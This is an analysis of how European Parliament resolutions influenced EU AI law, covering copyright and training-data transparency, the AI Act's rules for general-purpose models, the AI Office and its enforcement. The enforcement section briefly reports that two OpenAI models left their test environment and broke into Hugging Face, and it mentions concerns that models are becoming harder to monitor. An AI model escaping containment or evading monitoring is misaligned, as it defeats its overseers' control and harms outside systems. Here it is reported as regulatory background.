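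On patents, Parliament mostly restated existing law, which says that nobody can patent a mathematical method as such, but that it can form part of a patentable technical invention. In paragraph 12, it pointed out that inventors must describe an invention fully to get a patent, which is hard if nobody can explain how a model reasons. Parliament proposed no solution, and the EU could not easily have supplied one, because the European Patent Office works under a separate treaty that includes countries outside the EU.

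### Why no law on AI-generated works followed

On 25 November 2020, five weeks after the vote, the Commission published an intellectual property action plan, *Making the most of the EU’s innovative potential*, in which AI is one topic among many. In a passage that Complete Music Update quoted, the Commission wrote that creations and inventions by AI alone were "still mostly a matter for the future". It also said that AI systems should not count as authors or inventors.

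This agrees with Parliament's position on legal personality, but existing law already supported that position. AI4Media's *Intellectual property rights in AI initiatives* lists aims that the resolution and the action plan share, such as harmonised standards and balanced protection. These aims are too general to show that either text influenced the other. The Commission also relied on a study it published the same day as the action plan, which its contractors must have begun long before Parliament adopted the resolution in October.

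That study covered the use of AI in weather science, journalism and drug research. In *Study on Trends and Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post about their findings, Hugenholtz, Quintais and Gervais (2020) explained that copyright in output people produce with AI depends on whether the output belongs to the literary, scientific or artistic domain, whether a human put intellectual effort into it, whether that person made free and creative choices, and whether those choices show in the result.

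A composer who asks a program for 40 piano melodies, picks three, rewrites the harmony and joins them into one piece has copyright in the result because it shows her choices. If she types "sad piano music" and uploads the first melody that comes out, she probably has no copyright in it. But a listener can't tell the two apart, and the law presumes that the person named on a work is its author, so she may well succeed in claiming copyright in both.

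The Commission's main study of AI and intellectual property found existing copyright and patent rules broadly adequate, which gave the Commission a reason not to legislate. Extracts in barnoldlaw's *AI and EU Intellectual Property Policy* (2020) show that the researchers assumed no AI system creates anything wholly on its own, and that they left out training data and data mining. The study therefore did not address the dispute over training data that reached the courts a few years later.

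*Authorless AI-assisted productions*, a journal article on the EU debate, raises a question that remained open, which is whether the law needs to change to encourage investment if AI output has no author. Companies have since invested enormous sums in generative AI without a new right in its output, which is fairly strong evidence that the right was unnecessary. The politics also changed. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, writers and musicians were much more worried about AI companies copying their work than about people copying AI output. A new right in that output would have mostly helped the companies they were complaining about.

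In 2026 Parliament insisted that content generated entirely by AI should remain ineligible for copyright if it fails the usual criteria, and that its public domain status should be clear. Parliament had once asked the Commission to consider EU copyright rules for AI-generated works, but the idea was dropped and Parliament came to oppose it, as it did with electronic personality.

### The data mining exceptions of 2019

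The rule that matters most for training comes from the Copyright Directive, which the EU adopted on 17 April 2019, before the resolution. Text and data mining means using software to search large amounts of material for patterns. The software normally has to copy the material first, which requires the rights holder's permission unless an exception applies. The directive created two exceptions for mining (Margoni and Kretschmer, 2021). Article 3 covers scientific research, and Article 4 covers mining by anyone, including companies, unless the rights holder has opted out.

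The Commission's 2016 proposal covered only research organisations. Parliament and the Council added the general exception during negotiations. Parliament's rapporteur, Axel Voss, later drafted the 2020 liability request.

Under Article 4, a company may copy a work for mining if it has lawful access to the work, for example because it is freely available online, and the rights holder has not reserved the right. For online content, the reservation should be machine-readable. The usual method is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers (automated visitors) which pages to avoid. The company may keep its copies only as long as it needs them for mining.

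In paragraph 17 of the 2020 resolution, Parliament wrote that companies' use of protected works for AI should be judged under the existing exceptions, such as data mining, and it did not ask for changes. It wanted as much non-personal data as possible to be available for training, to reduce bias. In a recital, Parliament warned that AI could prevent the fair payment of human creators "whose original works" feed the technology, but it made no request based on this warning.

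### Where the AI Act's training-data rules came from

Two duties in Article 53 of the AI Act concern copyright. Companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting opt-outs. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. (Article 53 contains other duties too, which have a different history.)

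The Commission's 2021 proposal required neither a copyright policy nor a summary of training content. Parliament added the summary in its June 2023 amendments, but only for generative AI and only for training data protected by copyright. Reuters reported in April 2023 that some members had first wanted to ban the use of copyrighted material for training. Later that year, the negotiators added the copyright policy and extended the summary to all training content. Extending the summary was probably sensible, because copyright arises without registration, and a company that has copied billions of web pages can't easily tell which are protected.

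The best evidence that the 2020 resolution played a part in the 2023 amendment is another sentence in paragraph 17, where members wrote that auditable records of the non-personal data used over an AI system's life could make it easier to trace the use of protected works. The amendment had recognisably the same aim two and a half years later. But Parliament said only that such records "could" help, and it meant records that someone could audit, whereas the amendment required a summary for the public. The two texts also share no distinctive wording. For example, the phrase "sufficiently detailed summary" is in the amendment and the Act but not in the resolution. The Act's recitals on copyright do not cite the resolution either.

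The timing also counts against it. Members could have proposed the duty as soon as the Commission published its bill in April 2021, but the clause emerged in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT and the first big lawsuits by artists and photo agencies. There was also a practical argument for the duty, since rights holders who don't know whether and how a company used their content can neither enforce their rights nor sell licences (Matulionyte, 2026). Opting out is also of little use to them if they can't check whether companies respect it.

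Benifei is the only personal link between the 2020 resolution and the AI Act, having worked on both, but his known 2020 amendments concerned AI output and patents. Parliament deserves credit as a legislator for the required summary of training data, but the resolution probably had little or nothing to do with it.

### What a rights holder can find out

The Commission filled in the details in July 2025 with two documents. One is the copyright chapter of a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to respect robots.txt and other accepted machine-readable opt-outs, not to get around paywalls, to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and to handle complaints. They also tell rights holders how their crawlers work. The code encourages signatories that run search engines to separate search from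 training, so that a newspaper can opt out of training without disappearing from search results, but it does not require this. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering (2025)* presents the separation as a requirement.

The code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey Article 53.

The other document, the template for the public summary, requires companies to list the large public datasets they used, name their crawlers, state when they collected the data, and list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

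Suppose a regional newspaper in Slovenia adds an opt-out to its website in January 2025. A large AI company copied its articles in 2024 and again in 2025. If training counts as data mining, the 2024 copying was lawful because the newspaper had not yet opted out, but the 2025 copying needed a licence. The editor checks the company's summary of its training data to find out whether the 2025 copying happened. The company scraped two million domains and lists the largest 200,000, and the newspaper ranks 450,000th, so it does not appear. The editor can ask the company about the newspaper's domain, but the Commission only recommends that companies answer. A start-up that had scraped the same sites would list only 1,000 of them.

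The summary is therefore much more useful to a national broadcaster than to a small newspaper or a single photographer. The demands for transparency have changed a good deal over six years:

| Text | What companies would disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution, October 2020 | Auditable records of non-personal data, as a suggestion | Not stated |
| Parliament's amendments, June 2023 | Summary of copyright-protected training data | The public |
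| AI Act, 2024 | Summary of all training content | The public |
| Template, July 2025 | Large datasets and the top 10 per cent of scraped domains | The public |
| Resolution, March 2026 | An itemised list of every protected work, in a recital | Rights holders, possibly through an EU office |

### Parliament tries again in 2026

In June 2025, Voss started work on a new own-initiative report on copyright and generative AI. Paragraph 7 of his draft, as it appears in the compromise amendments (European Parliament, 2026), calls for a new copyright exception for AI training or a wider version of the existing one for data mining. The committee replaced this with a call for rules on licensing. Its *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026) is dated 25 February. The full Parliament adopted it on 10 March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according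 to the Parliament's summary.

The most consequential request in the European Parliament's adopted resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), is that when a company has not fully met the transparency duties, courts should presume it used protected works unless it proves otherwise (paragraph 24). The Slovenian newspaper would then no longer need to find its own articles in a dataset it cannot see. The 2024 directive on defective products uses the same kind of presumption. But Parliament's version would depend on the transparency duties "set out in this resolution", which go well beyond Article 53 and are not binding, so the EU would have to enact them first.

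The resolution also has some tensions. In paragraph 2, members call current copyright law insufficient and ask for an additional legal framework, while in paragraph 15 they ask for an assessment "without presupposing the need for legislative revision". In a recital they deny that information about the use of other people's content can be a trade secret, but in paragraph 12 they ask for trade secrets to be protected. COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) calls the report incoherent. COMMUNIA campaigns for the public domain and wider user rights, so its dislike of the stronger protection for press publishers was predictable, but its criticism of the drafting seems fair.

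The Commission replied in the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026).

| Parliament's request | Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Additional legal framework for licensing (paragraph 2) | Will explore the need for new measures |
| EU Intellectual Property Office to manage a list of opt-outs (10) | Finishing a study of a registry based on digital fingerprints of works, with no mention of the office |
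| Crawlers identify themselves, and companies keep records of crawling (12) | Refers to the template and will explore additional mechanisms |
| EU copyright law applies wherever training took place, and models that breach it are barred (16) | None |
| Payment for past use of protected works (21) | Discusses future licences only |
| Presumption of use (24) | Will look at ways to strengthen rights holders in enforcement |
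| No copyright for content that AI generates entirely (25) | None |
| Protection against deepfakes (27) | Will examine the options |

The Commission promised to review the Copyright Directive, including the data mining exceptions. The directive itself requires a review from June 2026 onwards, so the promise is not a concession to Parliament.

Parliament could have asked more forcefully, with a formal request for legislation under Article 225. Such a request has needed 361 votes since Parliament grew to 720 seats in 2024, and this resolution got 460. Some of those members might have balked at a formal request, but it could have lost 99 of their votes and still passed. The Commission could hardly have left paragraph 16 unanswered if it had been part of a formal request. Voss knew the procedure well from his 2020 liability request, but the fate of the AI Liability Directive may have convinced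 him that a formal request was not worth much.

### The question before the Court of Justice

The Court may settle some of this before the legislators do. In Like Company v Google Ireland, a Hungarian publisher sued over a chatbot's summary of an article from one of its websites. The case led to the Court's first hearing on generative AI and copyright, according to the IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* reports that on 3 November 2026 the Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, concluded that AI chatbots' real-time reuse of press publications may infringe publishers' rights. The judges often follow such advice but do not have to, and they had not ruled by early December.

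If they agree, existing law will give press publishers part of what Parliament requested in paragraph 6, which was control over the use of their articles in chatbot answers as well as in training.

The IP Helpdesk also covers a ruling of 14 April 2026 in a long dispute over a sample from a Kraftwerk recording. The Court defined the exception for pastiche, which lets artists imitate existing works within limits. The case did not involve AI, but the ruling will probably affect lawsuits over AI output that resembles a particular song or picture. Parliament had asked that any new measures against infringing output leave room for pastiche.

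The Court has not yet decided whether training a model counts as data mining under Article 4. The Commission expects it to interpret that exception in the Google case, and the AI Act's recitals are written on the assumption that the exception covers training. If the Court rules that the exception does not cover training, AI companies would need licences even from publishers who never opted out, and much of their copyright policies under Article 53 would be wrong.

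## Rules for general-purpose models, which the early resolutions had not requested

The copyright duties in Article 53 are part of Chapter V of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose AI models. These models, of which large language models are the best known, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. Chapter V is the part of the Act closest to AI safety, because it requires companies with the most capable models to look for and reduce dangers such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. Parliament did not request such rules in 2017 or 2020, and the Commission did not propose them in 2021.

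### What the early resolutions said about advanced AI

In recital P of its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament accepted that AI might one day surpass human intellect. Its closest approach to a request on this subject was paragraph 7, which asked the Commission and the member states to encourage research into long-term risks and opportunities and to start a public dialogue. The annex setting out the requested directive included neither idea. Members thought it appropriate, given the state of the technology, to start with liability. That was reasonable in February 2017, four months before researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

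Some of the safety duties in Chapter V do have forerunners in the two texts.

| Subject | Resolution of 2017 | Draft regulation of 2020 | Chapter V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Thorough assessment before operating a robot (voluntary code) | Developers of high-risk systems anticipate misuse (recital) | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Warnings | Engineers promptly disclose dangers to the public (voluntary code) | High-risk systems warn users of likely errors | Report serious incidents to the authorities |
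| Security | Designers make products secure | Minimum cybersecurity for high-risk systems | Protect the model and the computers it runs on |
| Stopping a system | Kill switches and reversible actions (voluntary) | Users can halt it or return it to a safe state | Commission can order a company to withdraw a model |
| AI beyond human control | Human control at all times; research into long-term risks | People can regain full control of high-risk systems when needed | Loss of control is a systemic risk |

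The forerunners are mostly voluntary or limited to high-risk systems, and most are standard safety practice in any industry. Chapter V does not include the most distinctive idea, reversibility, so companies do not have to build models whose actions people can undo. In 2020 the rapporteur, Ibán García del Blanco, was fairly relaxed about the long term, writing in his explanatory statement that human free will did not appear to be in danger "at the moment" (European Parliament).

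### Why a list of uses misses a general model

Parliament's 2020 draft applied its strict duties only to systems that fell under both a listed sector and a listed use.

| What happens | Listed sector? | Listed use? | High-risk in the 2020 draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank uses it to decide on loans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A supermarket uses it to answer customers | No | No | No |
| A criminal uses it to write malicious software | No | No | No |
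| During a test, it breaks into another company's computers | No | No | No |

The bank's loan tool would need an assessment by a national authority, but an examiner checking it for bias would have no reason to test whether the underlying model can write malicious software. The last two cases are the dangerous ones, and they depend on what the model can do, whatever its maker intended. The developer also has to test for these abilities before release, when nobody knows who will use the model or for what.

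The Commission's 2021 proposal had the same weakness. It sorted AI by intended purpose, as *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models (2024)* explains, and a general model has no single purpose. Parliament still supported this approach in its May 2022 resolution on AI in a digital age. Members were convinced that the law should not always regulate AI as a technology, and that the strictness of rules should depend on the risk from using a system (European Parliament). Legislators did not follow this advice consistently, since Chapter V of the AI Act regulates general-purpose models themselves.

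### How the rules got into the Act

Governments noticed the problem before Parliament did. The Council had a draft on general-purpose AI in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT.

| Date | Who | Position on general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenia, chairing the Council | Exempt, unless someone adapts it to a high-risk use |
| May 2022 | France, chairing the Council | High-risk requirements if it could have high-risk uses |
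| December 2022 | Council | The same, but the Commission decides later how they apply |
| June 2023 | Parliament | Duties for every foundation model |
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct, at first without penalties |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council | Light duties for all models, heavier ones for the most capable |

The Council adopted its position unanimously, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation (2024)*. It did so on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the release cannot explain the Council's text. The text still regulated uses, but extended to products with many uses. A company could avoid the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions.

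The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, had already asked for attention to general-purpose AI in its August 2021 comments on the Commission's proposal. The first Council draft took the opposite approach, so the comments had little immediate effect. OpenAI also lobbied EU officials, telling them in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, as Time magazine reported the following year.

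Parliament changed the approach in June 2023 with Article 28b of its amendments, which placed duties on developers of foundation models, whatever the models were used for. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* describes Parliament's text as the only draft with detailed rules on such models. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts in testing, and register their models in the EU database. They would also have had to achieve appropriate levels of "corrigibility", roughly people's ability to correct a model. This requirement was the closest to the reversibility that Parliament wanted for robots in 2017, but the negotiators dropped it.

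In April 2023, twelve members of Parliament, including the AI Act's rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, published a reply to the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They found parts of the call alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and promised rules tailored to foundation models. The rapporteurs had circulated a first draft of such rules in March, before the call appeared, so the campaign probably added urgency to work that ChatGPT had prompted.

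A group at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Parliament's definition closely follows theirs. None of this vocabulary appears in the resolutions of 2017 or 2020.

Opposition grew in autumn 2023, when negotiators began to discuss heavier duties for the most capable models. Google (2023) argued in an October position paper that safety depends on how people use a model, that neither size nor popularity predicts risk, and that the Act should cover general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses. In November, France, Germany and Italy made much the same argument in a joint paper. They wanted companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

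The French government wanted to protect Mistral, a Paris start-up that provides open-source AI. *Comparative Global AI Regulation (2024)* describes President Emmanuel Macron's open lobbying for exemptions for open-source providers, along with pressure from large technology companies and from LAION, a German non-profit that supports open-source AI. The lobbying was awkward for France, which had drafted binding requirements for general-purpose AI 18 months earlier.

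The compromise emerged in the first week of December. On 7 December, during the final talks, an expert at a German press briefing thought two levels of rules very likely, one for all foundation models and one for those with a high impact (Science Media Center (2023)). People with different concerns had suggested something similar. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* proposed that every developer should identify risks, test and document, but less rigorously for models that were not systemic. *The EU AI Act needs a definition of high-risk foundation models*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, warned that Parliament's draft would kill European start-ups and open-source projects, and called for a narrower category.

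The final deal is weaker than either Parliament's text or Bruegel's idea because it does not require developers of ordinary general-purpose models to assess risks. The threshold for stricter rules probably made the deal easier for France to accept, since Mistral's models were well below it at the time. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, summed up the change as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk.

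The part about losing control of AI has a well-documented source in international diplomacy, rather than in recital P of the 2017 resolution. Recital 110 of the Act mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase also found in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at a British summit on AI safety on 1 November 2023. The recital's warning about models that copy themselves or train other models matches a code of conduct that the G7 countries had published two days before the summit. Unusual shared phrases like these are the best evidence of borrowing.

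### Which models carry systemic risk

A general-purpose model falls into the stricter category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Regulatory Markets (2023)* explains that the Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

A common rule of thumb for estimating the number is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

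6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations

This model is just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25 operations, and the company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks. The company may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a smaller model and change the threshold.

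Google had a point that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each operation, so a model below the threshold today may do more than one that crossed it in 2023. But a company knows how much computing power went into a model before release, while it cannot know the model's future uses, and the threshold only creates a presumption. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, a critical article from the International Bar Association, instead faults the definition of systemic risk as somewhat circular and objects that the Commission alone designates models, on vague criteria. The rule needs that discretion to keep up with new models.

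### The duties and the code of practice

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, and meet the copyright duties. Most of Chapter V concerns this kind of disclosure, and only the summary of training data goes to the public (Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024)). Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also:

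- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

These duties are so general that a company could meet them with a little testing or a great deal. The details are in the code of practice, which independent experts drafted with about 1,000 participants and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A signatory writes a framework that states in advance how much risk it will accept, tests each model against it, normally with outside evaluators, and sends the AI Office a report before release. Deadlines for a first incident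 report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

The signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The first list, published in August 2025, included none of the large Chinese developers. The European Commission counts most of the relevant providers as signatories. A company that stays out, as Meta did, must show by other means that it complies with Article 55 of the AI Act.

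Parts of the code remain open to interpretation. More than a year after the code was published, the European Commission issued *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of just one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. According to the study, a provider must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. The study adds a detailed checklist based partly on other safety-critical industries.

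### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists its new powers to demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and get access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million.

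In July 2026, just before the system started, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the AI Act. A trade association for small technology firms described Europe's response as "silence" (Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*).

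The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Office wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and then risks a fine (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

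In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports an open letter to EU leaders on the subject. The three organisations behind the letter, joined by two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

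So far the Commission appears to have kept to its preference for dialogue, and it has announced no fine under Chapter V. Starting with questions is sensible only if someone can check the answers. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the letter, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). In late 2026 the Office was still asking outside experts for advice on one method of evaluating models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Call for participants*).

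### From the agency of 2017 to the AI Office

Parliament's most persistent request on AI was for an EU body to deal with it. The Commission rejected the idea of an agency in 2017, but Parliament repeated the request in various forms. In its 2020 text it suggested only a centre of expertise, and named the EU's cybersecurity agency, data protection supervisor and ombudsman as examples of bodies that could coordinate national authorities. In its 2023 amendments it asked for an independent "AI Office".

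The Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, before Parliament's final vote on the Act. It could do this quickly because the Office is a department of the Commission. A separate agency would have needed its own legal basis in the Act and its own budget, and governments would probably have argued at length over where to put it.

| | Agency requested in 2017 | AI Office in December 2026 |
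|---|---|---|
| Status | EU agency with a proper budget | Department of the Commission |
| Subject | Robots and AI | General-purpose models and some AI systems |
| Outside expertise | Technical and ethical experts on the staff | Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, plus a lead scientific adviser |
| Main work | Advise, monitor and recommend rules | Supervise companies, evaluate models |
| Power to fine | None requested | Yes, through the Commission |
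| Public register | Possibly for advanced robots | EU database of high-risk AI systems, run by the Commission |

The expert panel is the part of these rules closest to what Parliament requested in 2017. Parliament wanted people from several disciplines to monitor the technology and identify good practice. The panel, which the Commission appointed in 2026, includes experts in frontier AI, engineering, auditing and social effects, who advise on risks and evaluation methods (ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026)). It can also formally alert the Office to a dangerous model. But most regulators of complex technology have such advisers, and the EU's medicines agency has had scientific committees since the 1990s.

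The link between the European body requested in 2017 and the AI Office is only partly documented. The name "AI Office" comes from Parliament's 2023 amendments, and García del Blanco and Benifei were among the members who kept asking for a European body, which suggests that Parliament had some influence as a legislator. The only evidence that the 2017 resolution itself played a part is the sequence of requests, and no known Commission text credits it with the Office. The rules for general-purpose models better explain why the Office was created when it was. Once the negotiators had agreed to regulate a handful of companies whose models are on sale in every member state, it would have made little sense for 27 national authorities to test the same models separately.

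The separate agency that Parliament proposed in 2017 would have been somewhat more independent than the AI Office. The Commission, which includes the Office, supervises AI companies and also promotes the use of AI in European industry, and the Office itself works on both enforcement and innovation. The agency could only have advised, however, while the Office can demand access to a model. Parliament had also wanted the Commission, and the agency if one was created, to report every year on robotics and any action needed.

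## How often Parliament's requests become law

Four texts on AI are too few to show whether Parliament did unusually well or badly with them, but there are many others to compare them with. Between 2009 and 2014 alone, members adopted 572 ordinary own-initiative resolutions and 19 Article 225 requests, according to *The European Parliament as legislator* (Ridley, 2021). Political scientists have measured how often such texts are reflected in EU law, and Parliament's research service has counted the Commission's replies. The political scientists' results are more favourable to Parliament than the research service's.

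### Matching resolutions with later laws

In *European Parliament Resolutions*, the political scientist Amie Kreppel studied how both kinds of text affected the EU's legislative agenda from 1997 to 2015. Kreppel found a significant effect, larger than that of many national parliaments, whose members can table bills but often have little freedom to decide on them independently.

A later version of this research covers 2000 to 2015. The researchers collected resolutions and laws from EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and compared their keywords, giving rare words more weight. A word found 10 times counted three times as much as one found 1,000 times. They scored each pair of texts by dividing the number of keywords the two shared by the number of different keywords in both together. Good matches became scarce below a score of about 0.32, so they examined only the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs.

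For example, a resolution on robots might have the keywords robot, liability, damage, insurance, register and ethics, and a law on defective products might have liability, damage, insurance, product, software and defect. The texts share three of the nine different keywords, so the score, ignoring the weights, is 3 ÷ 9 = 0.33, just enough to count as a match. But this match would not be evidence that the resolution led to the law, because the Commission had begun the review that led to the 2024 directive on defective products before Parliament voted on robots in 2017.

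The researchers knew about this problem and thought it nearly impossible to establish where an idea began. As a safeguard, they checked that a resolution came before the Commission listed the subject as a legislative priority in its annual work programme. The AI ethics request of 2020 would have failed this check, because the Commission had listed its AI bill the day before Parliament voted. The robotics request would probably have passed and been wrongly counted as a source of the directive on defective products, because the Commission had already started a review but had not yet announced a bill.

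Three other limits matter when applying the results to AI:

- The researchers compared resolutions with finished laws, not with the Commission's proposals. They would therefore credit a resolution with passages that members added later by amendment, such as the AI Act's article on whistle-blowers. That is real influence, but Parliament exercised it as a legislator.
- Most of the successful resolutions took two years or more to appear in a law. The data on laws ended in early 2015, so resolutions from the last few years had little time to succeed.
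- Opposition from Eurosceptic members changed at about the same time as the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, which makes it hard to isolate what the treaty did.

### Citations in the Commission's documents

Webb and Kreppel (2021), in *The European Parliament's role as an informal EU agenda setter*, recorded every substantive reference to an own-initiative report in the Commission's legislative proposals and preceding policy papers from 2000 to 2017. They then tested whether the Commission's choice of which reports to cite could be explained by the salience of the subject (roughly, its prominence), links between Parliament and the other institutions, or ideology. Salience and institutional links best explained which reports were cited.

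A citation is better evidence than shared vocabulary because it proves that officials knew of the report, but it doesn't prove that the report changed anything. A related conference paper, *The Agenda Setting Influence of European Parliament Own Initiative Resolutions* (Kreppel and Webb, 2020), separates three things that a citation can reflect: Parliament put the subject on the agenda, Parliament shaped the content, or the Commission mentioned the report to show support for its own plan. The paper concludes that Parliament does set the agenda in some cases.

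The 2021 proposal for the AI Act fits the third description best. The Commission cited Parliament's ethics resolution, but it had announced the law in 2019 and taken most of the content from its own white paper. Counting citations would still classify the proposal as a success for Parliament. It would do the same for the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission presented as a follow-up to Parliament's 2020 request, although it left out the request's main idea and later withdrew the proposal.

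Gill and colleagues, writing for Parliament's research service, call Parliament's work on the AI Act a stand-out example of agenda-setting between 2019 and 2024. By the distinctions above, that label fits a little better before 2019, when Parliament asked for a law on robots and no other EU institution did. Between 2019 and 2024, Parliament influenced AI mostly through its amendments.

### Replies, promises and bills

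The record looks worse when individual requests are tracked. Ridley summarises a study by Parliament's research service of the legislative requests in resolutions from January 2017 to May 2019, including the robotics resolution. The Commission replied to 66 per cent of the requests and met the three-month deadline for 11 per cent. It carried out the action it had promised in 56 per cent of cases. If the last figure refers only to requests that received a reply, about 37 of every 100 requests led to the promised action (0.66 × 0.56 = 0.37). Even that overstates how often Parliament obtained legislation, because a promised action can be a study or a consultation.

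Figures for earlier years are similar. The Commission fully implemented about a third of Parliament's legislative requests between 2009 and 2014. An amendment on Parltrack, which cites a study for Parliament by Maurer and Wolf (2020), calls it deeply regrettable that only a third of Parliament's initiative procedures succeeded and that most Article 225 requests since 2011 had received no positive reply. In a 2022 resolution, Parliament made a similar complaint about the period up to 2019 and added that the Commission had generally missed its deadlines (European Parliament, *Parliament’s right of initiative*).

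A success rate of one third may not be as poor as members think. According to research that Ridley cites, only around 40 per cent of adopted EU legislation reflects the Commission's own priorities, as set out in its president's annual speech and its work programme.

At least up to 2021, there was no clear evidence that the Commission gave more weight to formal Article 225 requests than to ordinary resolutions. A formal request needs an absolute majority and much more preparation, so Members could reasonably ask what they gain beyond an explanation if the Commission refuses. The courts are unlikely to help Parliament challenge a refusal. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled on citizens' initiatives, a comparable procedure, and held that judges should intervene only if the Commission has made a manifest error.

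Maurer and Wolf proposed a stronger remedy, under which a request from Parliament would become a bill if the Commission failed to act. Parliament would then have to attach a full draft law to every request, and the EU would have to change its treaties.

### Thirteen requests from 2021 to 2024

In 2019, von der Leyen pledged to answer Parliament's Article 225 requests with legislation. The third edition of the European Parliamentary Research Service study covers 13 such requests from November 2021 to January 2024, and the Commission proposed a law on the same subject after at least six of them.

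| Subject | Parliament's request | Commission's bill | Had the Commission already planned a law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal migration | November 2021 | April 2022 | Yes, since 2020 |
| Online violence against women | December 2021 | March 2022 | Yes, since September 2021 |
| Cross-border associations | February 2022 | September 2023 | No sign of it |
| European Works Councils, which represent staff of multinational companies | February 2023 | January 2024 | No sign of it |
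| Traineeships | June 2023 | March 2024 | In part: it had planned to revise its guidelines |
| Legal obstacles in border regions | September 2023 | December 2023 | Yes, a bill from 2018 was stuck in the Council |

Six of the 13 requests became law, which is more than a third. But in half of these cases, as with the AI ethics request, the Commission had announced or even published a bill before Parliament asked. The law on works councils is a much better example of Parliament's influence. Parliament asked for a revision that the Commission had not planned, the Commission proposed one within a year, and the EU adopted it in 2025.

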